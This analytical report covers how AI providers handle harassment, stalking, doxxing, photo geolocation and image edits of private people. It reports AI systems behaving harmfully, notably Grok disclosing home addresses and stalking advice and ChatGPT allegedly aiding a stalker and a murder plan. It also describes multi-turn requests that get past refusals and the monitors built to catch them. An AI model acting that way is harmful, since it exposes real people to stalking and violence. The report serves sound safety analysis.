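The tools in *AgentHarm* are synthetic, so no message reaches anyone and the targets are in effect invented, even when a task uses a real name. The tasks are also explicitly malicious, which makes them easier to recognise than much real harassment. A model could refuse all of them and still write the accusation against Martin for a user who doesn't say it is false.

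In its own tests of agents, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful tasks and avoiding harmful actions. OpenAI's examples are fraud and planning a violent attack, so the improvement may not extend to harassment.

### Chatbots that impersonate a private person

Some services, such as Character.AI, let users create a chatbot with a name and personality and publish it for others to talk to. Loh's *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* describes how Drew Crecente learned from a Google Alert in October 2024 that someone had used Character.AI to make a chatbot of his daughter, Jennifer Ann, without his consent. Her former boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was in her last year of high school in Austin.

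NDTV reported that the profile had Jennifer's full name and yearbook photo, along with an invented biography describing her as a video game journalist. It called her a "knowledgeable and friendly AI character". According to the *Drew Crecente* entry in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, Character.AI removed the chatbot after the case came to light and acknowledged that the chatbot broke its rule against impersonation.

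Character.AI therefore had a suitable rule but didn't apply it in time. A harassment classifier probably wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the profile was hostile. The harm came from presenting a murdered girl as a chatbot, and the evidence was her name and photo. The biography may have made detection harder, since an invented career fits a fictional character.

To catch the chatbot before publication, Character.AI would have needed a check that treats a full name combined with a realistic photo as a sign that the profile probably depicts a real person. It could then have held the profile back and asked the creator whether that person had agreed. But a dishonest creator could have given a false attestation (an unverified statement of consent), so a reviewer would also have had to search for the name. The search would probably have turned up Jennifer's murder and shown the reviewer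 that she could not have consented.

The search is not difficult. A free alert service found the profile because Jennifer's father had set up an alert for her name. But Character.AI would have had to run a search for every new profile with a full name and a realistic photo, including those of historical figures and of users who want a chatbot of themselves.

A provider that reviewed only its most popular chatbots to save work would have missed this one. The Daily Dot reported that the chatbot received 69 inquiries before its removal, whereas popular characters on the service had received more than 20 million.

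Other impersonations are easier to spot. The man in the 404 Media case allegedly put a woman's personal information into his chatbots. A provider has good reason to block a chatbot whose instructions contain a home address or phone number, even without knowing whose it is. The reported contents of Jennifer's profile included no such details.

The Daily Dot reported that Jennifer's father wrote to Character.AI demanding that it block any further attempts to recreate her. This is easier than catching the first chatbot, because the company now has her name and photo. Hash matching could stop someone from uploading the same file again, but not necessarily a different picture of her. A filter on her name would catch chatbots that use new pictures, but it would also block anyone else called Jennifer Crecente who wanted to make a chatbot of herself.

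## Targets who are never named

Many harmful requests contain no name. People often write to a chatbot as they would to a friend, and call the target "my ex" or "that woman at reception". The model could learn very little from a private individual's name, so it loses little when the name is missing.

### What is left without a name

"My husband" is more precise than most names, since it normally refers to one living man. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband. Whether or not the allegation is true, a request for such a plan would make the danger to him obvious without his name. "My ex" is vaguer because the user may have several, but it still refers to a real person unless the user is writing fiction. A relationship also suggests that the target is a private individual, since most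 people's partners and exes are not public figures.

A role and a place can identify someone as well as a name can. Any patient there could work out who "the night receptionist at the Harbour Street clinic" is. The detail is fairly good evidence that she exists, and a model with web search could at least confirm that the clinic does. Her role also shows that a complaint about how she handled an appointment concerns her job.

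A username shows that an account exists, so somebody can probably receive whatever the user sends, but it shows much less about who that is. The account could belong to a teenager, a newspaper or a bot, and finding out which is a separate request with its own risks. The model doesn't need to know who owns the account to refuse a request for twenty replies that will drive the owner offline.

A pasted conversation usually contains the most evidence. It has the other person's own words, including typos and half-made plans that few people would bother to invent. It may also show what that person wants. If her last four messages ask the user to stop texting, a request for "one more message she can't ignore" is harassment, however affectionate the wording. But the user chooses what to paste, which weakens the evidence. In the complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (Edelson PC, 2026), Doe's lawyers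 say that one of the reports on her was presented as drawing on "recorded dialogue". They allege that ChatGPT worked entirely from her former boyfriend's side of the story.

When a request refers to someone only through a private joke, the provider has almost no way to tell that it targets a person. Suppose a man's colleagues call him Pineapple behind his back, and one of them asks for a cartoon of a pineapple crying at a desk. The request doesn't mention a person, so the provider could detect a target only from something else in the conversation, such as an earlier complaint about him.

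### Why a name is often unnecessary

A provider can already make two of the three judgements about the request "Write a post about a girl in my class that will make everyone laugh at how she smells." The girl is private, because being in someone's class is not a public role, and the use is hostile. The provider still has to judge whether she exists.

"My class" makes that likely, and adding the name "Chloe Marsh" would barely help. The model can refuse to write the post without finding out who she is. If the conversation suggests the user is writing a school story, the model can offer a scene in which the post appears, as it could with the message to Maren.

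OpenAI tries to block any generated sexual content involving minors, so a sexual picture of the girl would break its rules whether she was real or invented.

A description of a person, like a name, is not enough reason to refuse a request. A user who writes "A girl in my class keeps posting about how I smell. What should I say to her?" wants help with being bullied, but a user asking for a cruel post could also describe the target as "a girl in my class". A classifier that looks for full names would miss the request for the cruel post, and it might block a request for a retirement toast that includes the retiree's full name.

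A name does help when the description leaves the person's role unclear. "My boss" could be a cabinet minister or the owner of a small shop, and a satirical speech about the minister's policies deserves more latitude than one about the shop owner's marriage. Names also help a provider match a target's later complaint to the conversations about her.

### Harm that only the recipient can see

Suppose a woman has moved house to get away from a former partner. He asks an image generator for a watercolour of a green front door with a brass fox knocker, prints it and posts it to her. She recognises her new front door and realises that he has found it, but everyone else, including the provider, sees only a pleasant painting of a door.

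OpenAI acknowledged this gap in March 2025, when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o. It said it restricted clearly harmful images of a person's likeness, but that users might find ways to harass someone that would "only be apparent to the intended recipient". It invited people to report such abuse through its help centre and said it would keep adjusting its safeguards as new kinds appeared. It also said that bullying can be hard to tell from self-deprecating humour, and chose to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E.

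That seems reasonable for the door, since any rule strict enough to block the picture would also block many innocent pictures of doors. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the request doesn't contain the fact that makes the picture frightening. OpenAI's tests would probably miss the problem too. They used an automatic grader to check whether outputs broke OpenAI's policies, and it would presumably have passed the picture of the door.

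This leaves the recipient to report it, and she may not know which company's tool made the picture. OpenAI attaches metadata about an image's origin, but a printed copy doesn't include it. OpenAI also has internal tools that help it assess whether its products made an image, and these might work on a scan. Even then, she would have to convince someone at OpenAI that a picture of a door is a threat.

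### How much context helps

Private messages are useful for studying this problem because their meaning often depends on earlier messages. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) used 80,053 Instagram direct messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had risk factors for suicide.

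Seven young adults labelled 14,604 of the messages. Two people judged each message after seeing the ten before it, and a third person settled disagreements. The researchers then excluded the messages the donors themselves had sent and three messages used as examples in the prompts. This left 7,525 messages, of which 40 were harassment.

The researchers gave Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, each message along with the 50 before it. If the model labeled the message as harassment, they prompted it again to reconsider more cautiously, which cut false alarms from 156 to 109. They compared this method with toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, and with a vote among 30 classifiers trained on public datasets of harassment and cyberbullying.

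| System | Harassing messages caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout with context | 24 | 109 | 18% |
| toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 9% |
| Vote among 30 classifiers | 16 | 82 | 16% |

Llama 4 Scout's recall was 60%, compared with 40% for the vote and 33% for toxic-bert. Context may explain only part of the difference, because Llama 4 Scout is also a far more capable model and the researchers didn't test it without the earlier messages. They also refined its prompts over dozens of rounds using the same messages on which they scored it, which probably inflated the result. With only 40 harassing messages, a few chance detections would change the figures noticeably.

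Context also helps only if a system can use it. Toxic-bert did worse when the researchers gave it whole conversations instead of single messages, probably because it was trained mainly on short texts.

The messages that Llama missed tended to be indirect. The researchers paraphrase one as "I've already loathed him for a long time, like many years". It expresses lasting hostility towards someone but contains no insult or threat that would be decisive on a cautious second look.

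People found the task difficult too. The two labellers agreed on 97.2% of messages, but mostly because nearly all of the messages were harmless. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.112, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labellers were also outsiders, so they could easily have labelled a message as harmless when it would frighten only the teenager who received it. Any system that gave the same label would have been marked correct.

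An AI provider usually has much less information than Llama had here. Llama had access to both sides of a conversation on the service where the harassment took place. A chatbot's provider sees the user's request and whatever the user pastes in, but doesn't see the message arrive or the recipient's reply. The recipient may also have years of history with the sender, and if the two had never written about the green door, even all their earlier messages wouldn't reveal what it meant.

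### One aim spread over several requests

A provider sees everything the user types into its service, so it can look for harm that builds up over a conversation. A user might describe a colleague, then ask what she seems insecure about, and then ask for a friendly note that mentions it. The note could pass any check if reviewed alone, but the three requests together suggest that the user wants to exploit her insecurity.

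*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces HarmAmp, a benchmark that measures how much difference this makes. The researchers took harmful requests from two older test sets, keeping those that needed at least three stages of work and rewriting others so that they did. For example, they considered a request for a cruel reply to a tweet too short, and suggested expanding it into a coordinated harassment campaign. The benchmark has 432 malicious scenarios in 12 risk categories and 446 benign ones that test for false refusals.

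For 132 of the malicious scenarios, the study compared two ways of asking. In one, the model received the whole harmful aim in a single query. In the other, a second language model played the user and pursued the same aim step by step, adapting to each answer. The harm score is the percentage of cases in which an automatic classifier labeled the model's output harmful.

| Model | Aim stated in one query | Same aim over a conversation | Conversation with TrajSafe |
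|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% |

GPT-5-mini refused every request that stated its aim openly but gave harmful help in 19 of the 132 conversations. Some of the increase may come from models having several chances to fail in each conversation. Even so, one usable answer is enough to harm the target. All three models are small or fairly old as of late 2026, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

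The scores cover topics from drugs to malware, with no separate figure for harassment. The closest category is what Guo and colleagues call targeted profiling, in which the model turns the user's details about a particular target into something the user can act on. It accounts for 23.1% of the plans. No scenario targets a real individual, and every conversation takes place in a single session.

TrajSafe, in the last column of the table, is a small model that Guo and colleagues trained to monitor a conversation as it develops. At each turn it can stay silent, or tell the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, limit its answer, steer towards something safer or refuse. It did better than existing classifiers, even though they also received the whole conversation. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checked the user's messages, it cut Llama's harm score to 29.55% but raised false refusals in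 the benign conversations from 8.90% to 55.48%. TrajSafe raised them to 11.64%. TrajSafe's training scenarios came from the same collection as its test, which may have helped it, but it also cut Llama's score from 73.08% to 15.38% on conversations built from *AgentHarm*.

In one test conversation, a parent wants to secretly install spyware on their unnamed 16-year-old's phone and read the child's texts. Over five turns, the parent switches between asking for secrecy and describing the same monitoring as ordinary parental control. TrajSafe intervened on the two turns about secrecy but not on the other three.

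Guo and colleagues present this as evidence that the monitor tracks intent rather than keywords, but it can be read another way. Once the parent has asked how to hide the software, a later, more respectable question about reading texts probably serves the same plan, so a monitor that follows the whole conversation should arguably still treat that question as suspicious.

### What an account's history can show

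Harassment can also be spread over weeks and many separate chats. For example, a user might ask in March how to get over a breakup, in April what time shifts end at a particular hospital, and in May for a picture of a green door. An account reviewer who reads all three requests has reason to worry that the door is his ex's, but the image generator received only the last one.

Targeting is harder to detect when the user never names the person. A user may write "my ex" in one chat, "L" in another and "she" in a third, and the reviewer has to infer that all three refer to the same woman. That inference can be wrong, since a user may have more than one ex. Each provider also sees only what happens on its own service.

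When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Its criteria for this are flexible because a user planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing.

OpenAI also says it may contact "others who are best positioned to help". For users in distress, it describes alerts to a teenager's parents and, in a feature still to come in April 2026, to a contact an adult user has chosen. It doesn't mention warning the person a user is threatening.

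A target can report the user to OpenAI herself, but she may struggle to give it the information it needs if she has no shared chat or custom chatbot to point to. Her own name may not help if the user never typed it. The user's name or email address, which Doe provided, would probably be most useful because OpenAI could use it to find the account. But the target would have to know who is harassing her and that he used ChatGPT.

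A drawback of account review is that staff read private conversations, many of them innocent. If reviewers had checked every message that Llama flagged in the Instagram study, they would have read 109 harmless messages to find 24 that were harassment, along with enough of the teenagers' surrounding conversations to tell them apart. Chatbot logs may be just as personal, because people use chatbots to work through breakups and family quarrels.

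Someone documenting abuse is especially likely to draw attention. A woman who records each time her ex drives past her house builds up a history about one man, his car and his movements, which an automated system could mistake for a stalker's. A human reviewer can probably tell the difference, but only by reading what she wrote. OpenAI limits reviewers' access, keeps their work on secure systems and binds them to confidentiality. These measures limit the damage, but she still loses some privacy to a process meant to protect people like her.

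### Stalking cases in court

Courts have dealt with several men who used AI systems while stalking women, though the systems' contribution is often less certain than the men's actions.

Brett Dadig, a self-styled influencer from near Pittsburgh, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026), he harassed 11 women, turning up at their homes and workplaces, posting pictures of them without their consent and revealing their names and locations. Several worked at gyms or fitness studios. WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026) reports that in October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable".

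The evidence about ChatGPT's role is weaker. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* quotes prosecutors as alleging that Dadig called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue his podcast because "haters" meant money. Much of this comes from Dadig's own remarks on the podcast. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* likewise attributes the claim of encouragement to Dadig. His guilty plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not what ChatGPT wrote.

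Dadig said that he asked ChatGPT about his future wife, and that it advised him to keep messaging women and to visit places where the "wife type" gathers, such as athletic communities. This would be ordinary dating advice for most single men, but Dadig had been harassing women at gyms, and several gyms in Pittsburgh had banned him. If his account is accurate, it shows how a target can be missing from a request altogether. It matters a great deal whether he had told ChatGPT about the bans, but the remarks quoted from the indictment don't make this clear.

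In another case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to Darren Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida who had used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He took a plea deal in August 2026 on charges that included threats to kill or injure and cyberstalking. El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had bought several weapons and was watching her schedule. The case shows that review can work, but it doesn't show how often, because few users will describe a target and a means so plainly.

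Authorities learned of James Strahler's case without any reported alert from a provider. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking former partners, and his crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* traces the investigation to reports made to local police and a sheriff's office before the FBI became involved. He received 15 years, according to Cole (2026) in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

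Doe's lawsuit, the main attempt by a stalking victim to hold a provider responsible, includes claims of negligence, defective design and failure to warn (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). Her lawyers allege that the boyfriend's account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was stalking. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies over bomb threats and an armed assault. Edelson PC writes that he was found unfit for trial and sent to a mental health facility, but was due to be let out because the state had made a procedural mistake. These allegations and events do not prove that ChatGPT caused what he did.

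Doe wants the court to make OpenAI act on reports of abuse and warn the people its own records identify as targets. OpenAI has resisted a duty to warn in a different case, over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the shooter planned. That would be harder to argue against Doe, who wrote to the company about her stalker months before his arrest.

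A duty to warn would be much harder to carry out for someone who appears in the records only as "my ex". OpenAI would first have to work out who she was, perhaps by searching the user's chats for her workplace or her street. If it guessed wrong, it would frighten an uninvolved person and reveal the user's private conversations to her.

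## Requests to find or identify someone

Some users ask a chatbot to find out where their target lives, or who is behind an account or in a photo. Wrongly answering such a request is especially harmful because the provider can't take back an address once the user has it.

### From a name to a profile

A model's training covers few private people, but web search lets it look them up. The model writes a query, reads the results, uses details from them to refine the query, and repeats this until it has an answer. A staff page might give a woman's job, a running club's results her age and town, and a people-search site run by a data broker (a company that collects and sells personal information) her street. Anyone can open each of these pages, but few people would have bothered to combine the details.

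In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a search like this can find. They built an AI agent and gave it only the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer science researchers. Running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person for less than $3, and 93% of them were correct. In about the same time, human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct.

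Academics leave more traces online than most people, so the team repeated the test with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. The agent still found about 68 facts about each person in six minutes. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city and from another city at weekends. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey, the location of the family home and a rough income, none of which appeared in any single post.

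Chen and colleagues also gave the task to ordinary AI products. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the time without web search and never with it. Google's Deep Research, which used the same model but searched for several minutes before writing a report, refused every time. The model refused only 3% of the time in the researchers' own agent. Refusals therefore depended heavily on the product built around the model. Similar research products from four other companies never refused. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

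### Why "it's already public" isn't enough

Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that passing on information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared that information, even if it was never secret. On this view, whether a case violates privacy depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on.

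For example, a county shows a homeowner's address in its property records to people who ask, so that anyone can check who owns a piece of land. A data broker then copies the record, links it to the owner's name and sells it to strangers. The address and the homeowner are the same, but the sender, the likely recipients and the terms of sharing have changed.

*Dear Chatbots* (Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, describes how data brokers and chatbots have made it easier to find someone. A stranger using paper records generally had to know roughly where the person lived and visit a government building. With a data broker, the stranger needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. A chatbot can then do most of the work of sorting through people who share that name.

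One objection is that phone books printed most people's addresses for decades and few readers thought this a violation. But each phone book covered one area, and a household could ask to be left out. Deciding what the norms are is a harder problem. Court records are open partly so that strangers can examine them, and people disagree about how open they should be online. A provider can use the theory to answer the claim that information is "already public", but it works less well as a formula for deciding each request.

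### Refusing an answer and refusing a method

For EPIC, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", without giving a name. All four declined. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Gemini named four people-search sites and described several kinds of public record. ChatGPT described similar sources but named people-search sites only after he asked for a list, which included ten. Both warned against stalking.

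This was a small test, and without a name the chatbots had nobody to look up. But it does distinguish between refusing to give an answer that exposes a particular person and refusing to explain a method, which is general knowledge that any search engine can supply.

Sherman finds Gemini's reply troubling because so many people use chatbots for easy instructions. The reply probably saves a stalker some effort, but a woman hiding from a stalker needs the names of the same sites so she can ask them to remove her details. A reasonable rule would let the chatbot explain in general how people find addresses, but have it stop once the conversation concerns a particular person who doesn't want the user to find them.

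Grok did far worse on the easier part, refusing to answer. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré) describes a December 2025 test with the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. Grok gave a correct current home address for ten of them, an outdated one for seven and an accurate work address for four. It flatly declined only once. It often added unrequested phone numbers, or relatives and their addresses. In a dozen cases it gave details of the wrong people, which could lead a stalker to a stranger's home.

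ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similar requests, so refusing them was feasible. xAI's terms already prohibited "violating a person's privacy", but Grok evidently had no effective check to enforce this. The OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classes the disclosures as an incident because the harm had already happened. In a follow-up test, Dupré found that Grok also gave detailed advice on stalking.

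A provider could make such searches less productive, without judging users' motives, by removing people-search sites from the search results before the model reads them. According to Sherman, Grok's replies cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the addresses. Filtering would miss an address on an old personal website, but it would cut off the sites that exist mainly to sell addresses.

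### Naming the author of an anonymous account

Many private people use a pseudonym to write about an illness, an employer or a violent partner, and others use one for work. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Grok revealed the legal name and address of an adult film performer who had used a stage name since 2012.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The team summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search who the person was. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between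 $1 and $4.

People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't hiding, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these accounts are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also tested the agent on 33 real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some details redacted. The agent found nine apparently correct matches, though nobody could fully verify them.

How reliable a match is also depends on whether the right person is among the candidates. Suppose a system checks anonymous accounts against a list of employees. When the author is on the list, the system names the right person 45% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When the author isn't on the list, it still names a wrong person 5% of the time.

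If all the authors are employees, 90% of the names the method gives are correct. If only one author in ten is an employee, 1,000 accounts produce 45 correct names and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 47%. A careful user can restore precision by accepting only the most confident matches. A manager furious about an anonymous review may be less careful, and could punish an employee who didn't write it.

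Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, and removed the names. When told outright to identify the interviewee, the five best set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Three open-weight models did so 15% to 28% of the time without web search, so filtering search results would not stop every identification. Like the Hacker News users, these people had put a good deal about themselves online.

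The same study shows that a model may be able to identify someone it refuses to name. On 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6% when the researchers told the models not to identify people. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, did no worse than before.

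But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it in its searches. In 58%, the model still described the person in some detail, for example by job and institution, which would probably let a user find the name. An output check that looks only for names would pass these responses. To catch them, a provider has to examine what the model searched for and found, as well as the description it gives the user.

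Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block this kind of use, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all look harmless. They are probably right about someone who builds a dedicated tool, since each request the tool sends may look like ordinary office work, but they seem too pessimistic about a user who simply asks who runs an account.

### Finding where a photo was taken

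A photo can reveal where someone lives even if the user has no name or text to search. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photos in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models and 268 people without special training where the photos were taken. California law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 1,850 feet (564 metres). GPT-5 located 17.4% of the photos that precisely, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.7%, and the people 6.0%.

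Some models seldom gave a usable location. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 23% of the photos and GPT-4o for 13%. When GPT-4o answered, its median error was only 400 metres, which suggests that it answered mainly when it was confident. A low answer rate may therefore reflect uncertainty more than protection of privacy. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, consistently labelled the requests safe.

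Photos that people share may also be among the easier ones to geolocate. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, which did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

General-purpose models now seem to be a greater risk than specialist location tools. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photos within a kilometre of their true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. The best specialist tool scored 32.7%, but its reference collection included some of the test photos and other pictures by many of the same photographers. Without those photographers' pictures, it scored 12.1%. Most private people's photos are probably not in such a collection,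 so a stalker would do better with an ordinary chatbot, whose provider can at least refuse the request.

Refusing every question about where a photo was taken would be excessive, since many people only want to identify a place they visited, such as a castle. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) applied Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to 1,200 photos. Human annotators decided whether a model should give the exact place, only the city or country, or no useful location. They usually allowed an exact answer for a famous landmark but not for a political protest.

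No model's answers matched these judgements for even half of the photos. GPT-5 matched 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 matched 49.3%, but they usually erred in opposite directions. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6% of the photos and too little for 7.1%, while Claude revealed too much for 11.5% and too little for 39.2%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone whose home is in a photo.

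Some evidence suggests that models could do better. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, examined the internal activity of four small open models before they answered. A simple statistical model could predict the right level of detail from that activity for 54% to 59% of photos, while the models' own answers were right for only 28% to 47%. The internal activity contained some of the information needed to treat a private house differently from a landmark, but the answers didn't reliably reflect it.

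### Naming a person from a face

Providers have been stricter about identifying people in images than about identifying locations. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, OpenAI reported that in its tests the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people. The tests used photos of celebrities, politicians, and OpenAI employees, with the employees representing less public people. Anthropic likewise tells developers that Claude refuses to name people in images.

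A model can follow a rule against using anyone's face to work out their name. Like a ban on undressing people in photos, this rule applies equally to famous and private people. The model may still read a caption or name badge, and the background may still reveal where the person is. The rule also doesn't apply to face-search services run by other companies.

Blind users lose the most when a model refuses to identify people from their faces. Be My Eyes, an app that describes images for blind people, tested GPT-4V before its release. Its users often asked about the faces of people they met or came across in social media posts, which sighted people can see for themselves. OpenAI planned to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. A blind woman could then learn that a man with a grey beard is smiling in a family photo, but not that he is her brother. A provider could let her label the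 faces of relatives who agree to it, but it would then have to store those faces and check that the relatives had agreed.

### Searches with a good reason

Many people have a good reason to look for someone who hasn't given them an address. Their requests can look the same as a stalker's, but a chatbot can often help without revealing where the person lives.

| Search | Why it resembles stalking | Help that reveals no address |
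|---|---|---|
| Serving court papers on a former tenant | The tenant may be avoiding the user | Explain how to hire a process server or ask the court about other ways to serve papers |
| Checking whether a violent ex has moved nearby | The user wants a former partner's whereabouts | Suggest the police, a victims' advocate, or a service that reports an offender's release |
| Confirming a source's identity for a news story | The user is collecting details about a private person | Check the source's claims about their job and employer |
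| Finding a brother after twenty years | He may have cut off contact on purpose | Suggest a tracing service that can forward a letter |

A stated good reason is weak evidence here too, and evidence about what the target wants is better. If a user mentions that a woman blocked him, changed her number or moved without telling him, the chatbot should refuse to find her, whatever reason he gives. He may have court papers for her, but a process server can deliver them without telling him where she lives.

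The kind of detail requested also helps distinguish honest searches from harmful ones. Someone looking for a lost brother needs a way to write to him, and perhaps the name of his city. Hardly any honest search requires knowing when a private person leaves work or where their children go to school. A request for someone's routine is probably the strongest warning sign, especially after a request for their address.

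A chatbot can learn something from how the user responds to an indirect route. A forwarded letter lets the brother decide whether to reply, and most people who hope for a reunion can accept that. A user who rejects every option that gives the target a choice, and keeps asking for the address, deserves more suspicion. (Some will just be impatient.)

A provider could verify professionals such as process servers and journalists and give their accounts wider access, much as Google approves projects that depict celebrities. This would be inconvenient for freelancers, and a verified professional could still misuse the access to look for an ex.

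These signals can justify a refusal, but none is reliable enough to justify giving out a private person's home address. Refusing to give one to anybody seems the best default. Process servers and journalists have other sources, and most families can wait for a letter. The woman checking on her violent ex loses more, because she can't risk a letter that tells him she is looking, and the police may be slow to answer. But her ex could try to find her by sending the same request and describing himself as the victim, and a chatbot that accepts such accounts would probably give him her address.

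## Edited and generated pictures of real people

People usually make pictures of private targets by editing a photo, because an image model can rarely produce a private person's face from a name alone. The provider therefore receives a photo of the target before it produces anything, which is better evidence of a specific target than most text requests offer.

### An edit, step by step

Suppose a man uploads a holiday photo of his sister-in-law in a raincoat and asks ChatGPT to show her in underwear instead.

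OpenAI first checks the upload for child sexual abuse material, and a picture of a woman in a raincoat should pass. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it used tools from the child-protection organisation Thorn for these checks. When an upload matches a known abuse image, OpenAI bans the user and reports the match to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

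The person classifier then labels the photo as showing an adult, a child or no photorealistic person, with "child" applied if both an adult and a child appear. When the classifier was new, OpenAI didn't allow any edits to photorealistic pictures of children, so a nephew in the background would have blocked the request. Without the nephew, the label is "photorealistic adult", which rules out very few edits.

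The system also has to consider the picture and the prompt together, because either can seem harmless alone. "Swap the raincoat for underwear" could refer to a shop dummy, and the photo alone is an ordinary holiday picture. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model screens requests first. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and images that the generator is about to receive. OpenAI trained it to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as the content of the policies. OpenAI lists combined analysis of picture and prompt as a safeguard for Images 2.5 but not for the previous version, Images 2.0, although that version's safety reasoning model also received both.

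If the request gets this far, the generator makes a picture, but it may not be the one the user wanted. For example, it might put the woman in a summer dress. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), this version is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos and follows instructions more reliably over several rounds of editing. Most people want this when they tidy up a family portrait, but it also makes a fake picture of a sister-in-law look more like her.

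Finally, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Underwear is easy to recognise, whatever the prompt said. A picture of the same woman asleep in a doorway with a bottle is harder to judge because it would be fine if she were invented, so the check has to take into account that her face came from an upload. Repeated editing makes this more difficult, since by the third round the input is itself a generated picture.

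### How accurate the person classifier was

OpenAI tested the person classifier on almost 4,000 images, some photorealistic and some not, and published the results in March 2025.

| Label | Images of this kind in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

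The classifier missed only about 20 of the 2,033 photorealistic people. About one in ten of the images it labelled as a photorealistic person showed something else, such as a cartoon. For a safeguard, mislabelling a cartoon is a better error than missing a person, because it may annoy the image's owner but leaves no one unprotected.

It was much worse at telling adults from children. It labeled 78% of adults correctly, and since it missed so few people, it must have labeled nearly all the other adults as children. OpenAI had tuned it to count borderline cases as children. Because edits to pictures of children were blocked, a young-looking woman of 25 might have been unable to brighten her own holiday photo.

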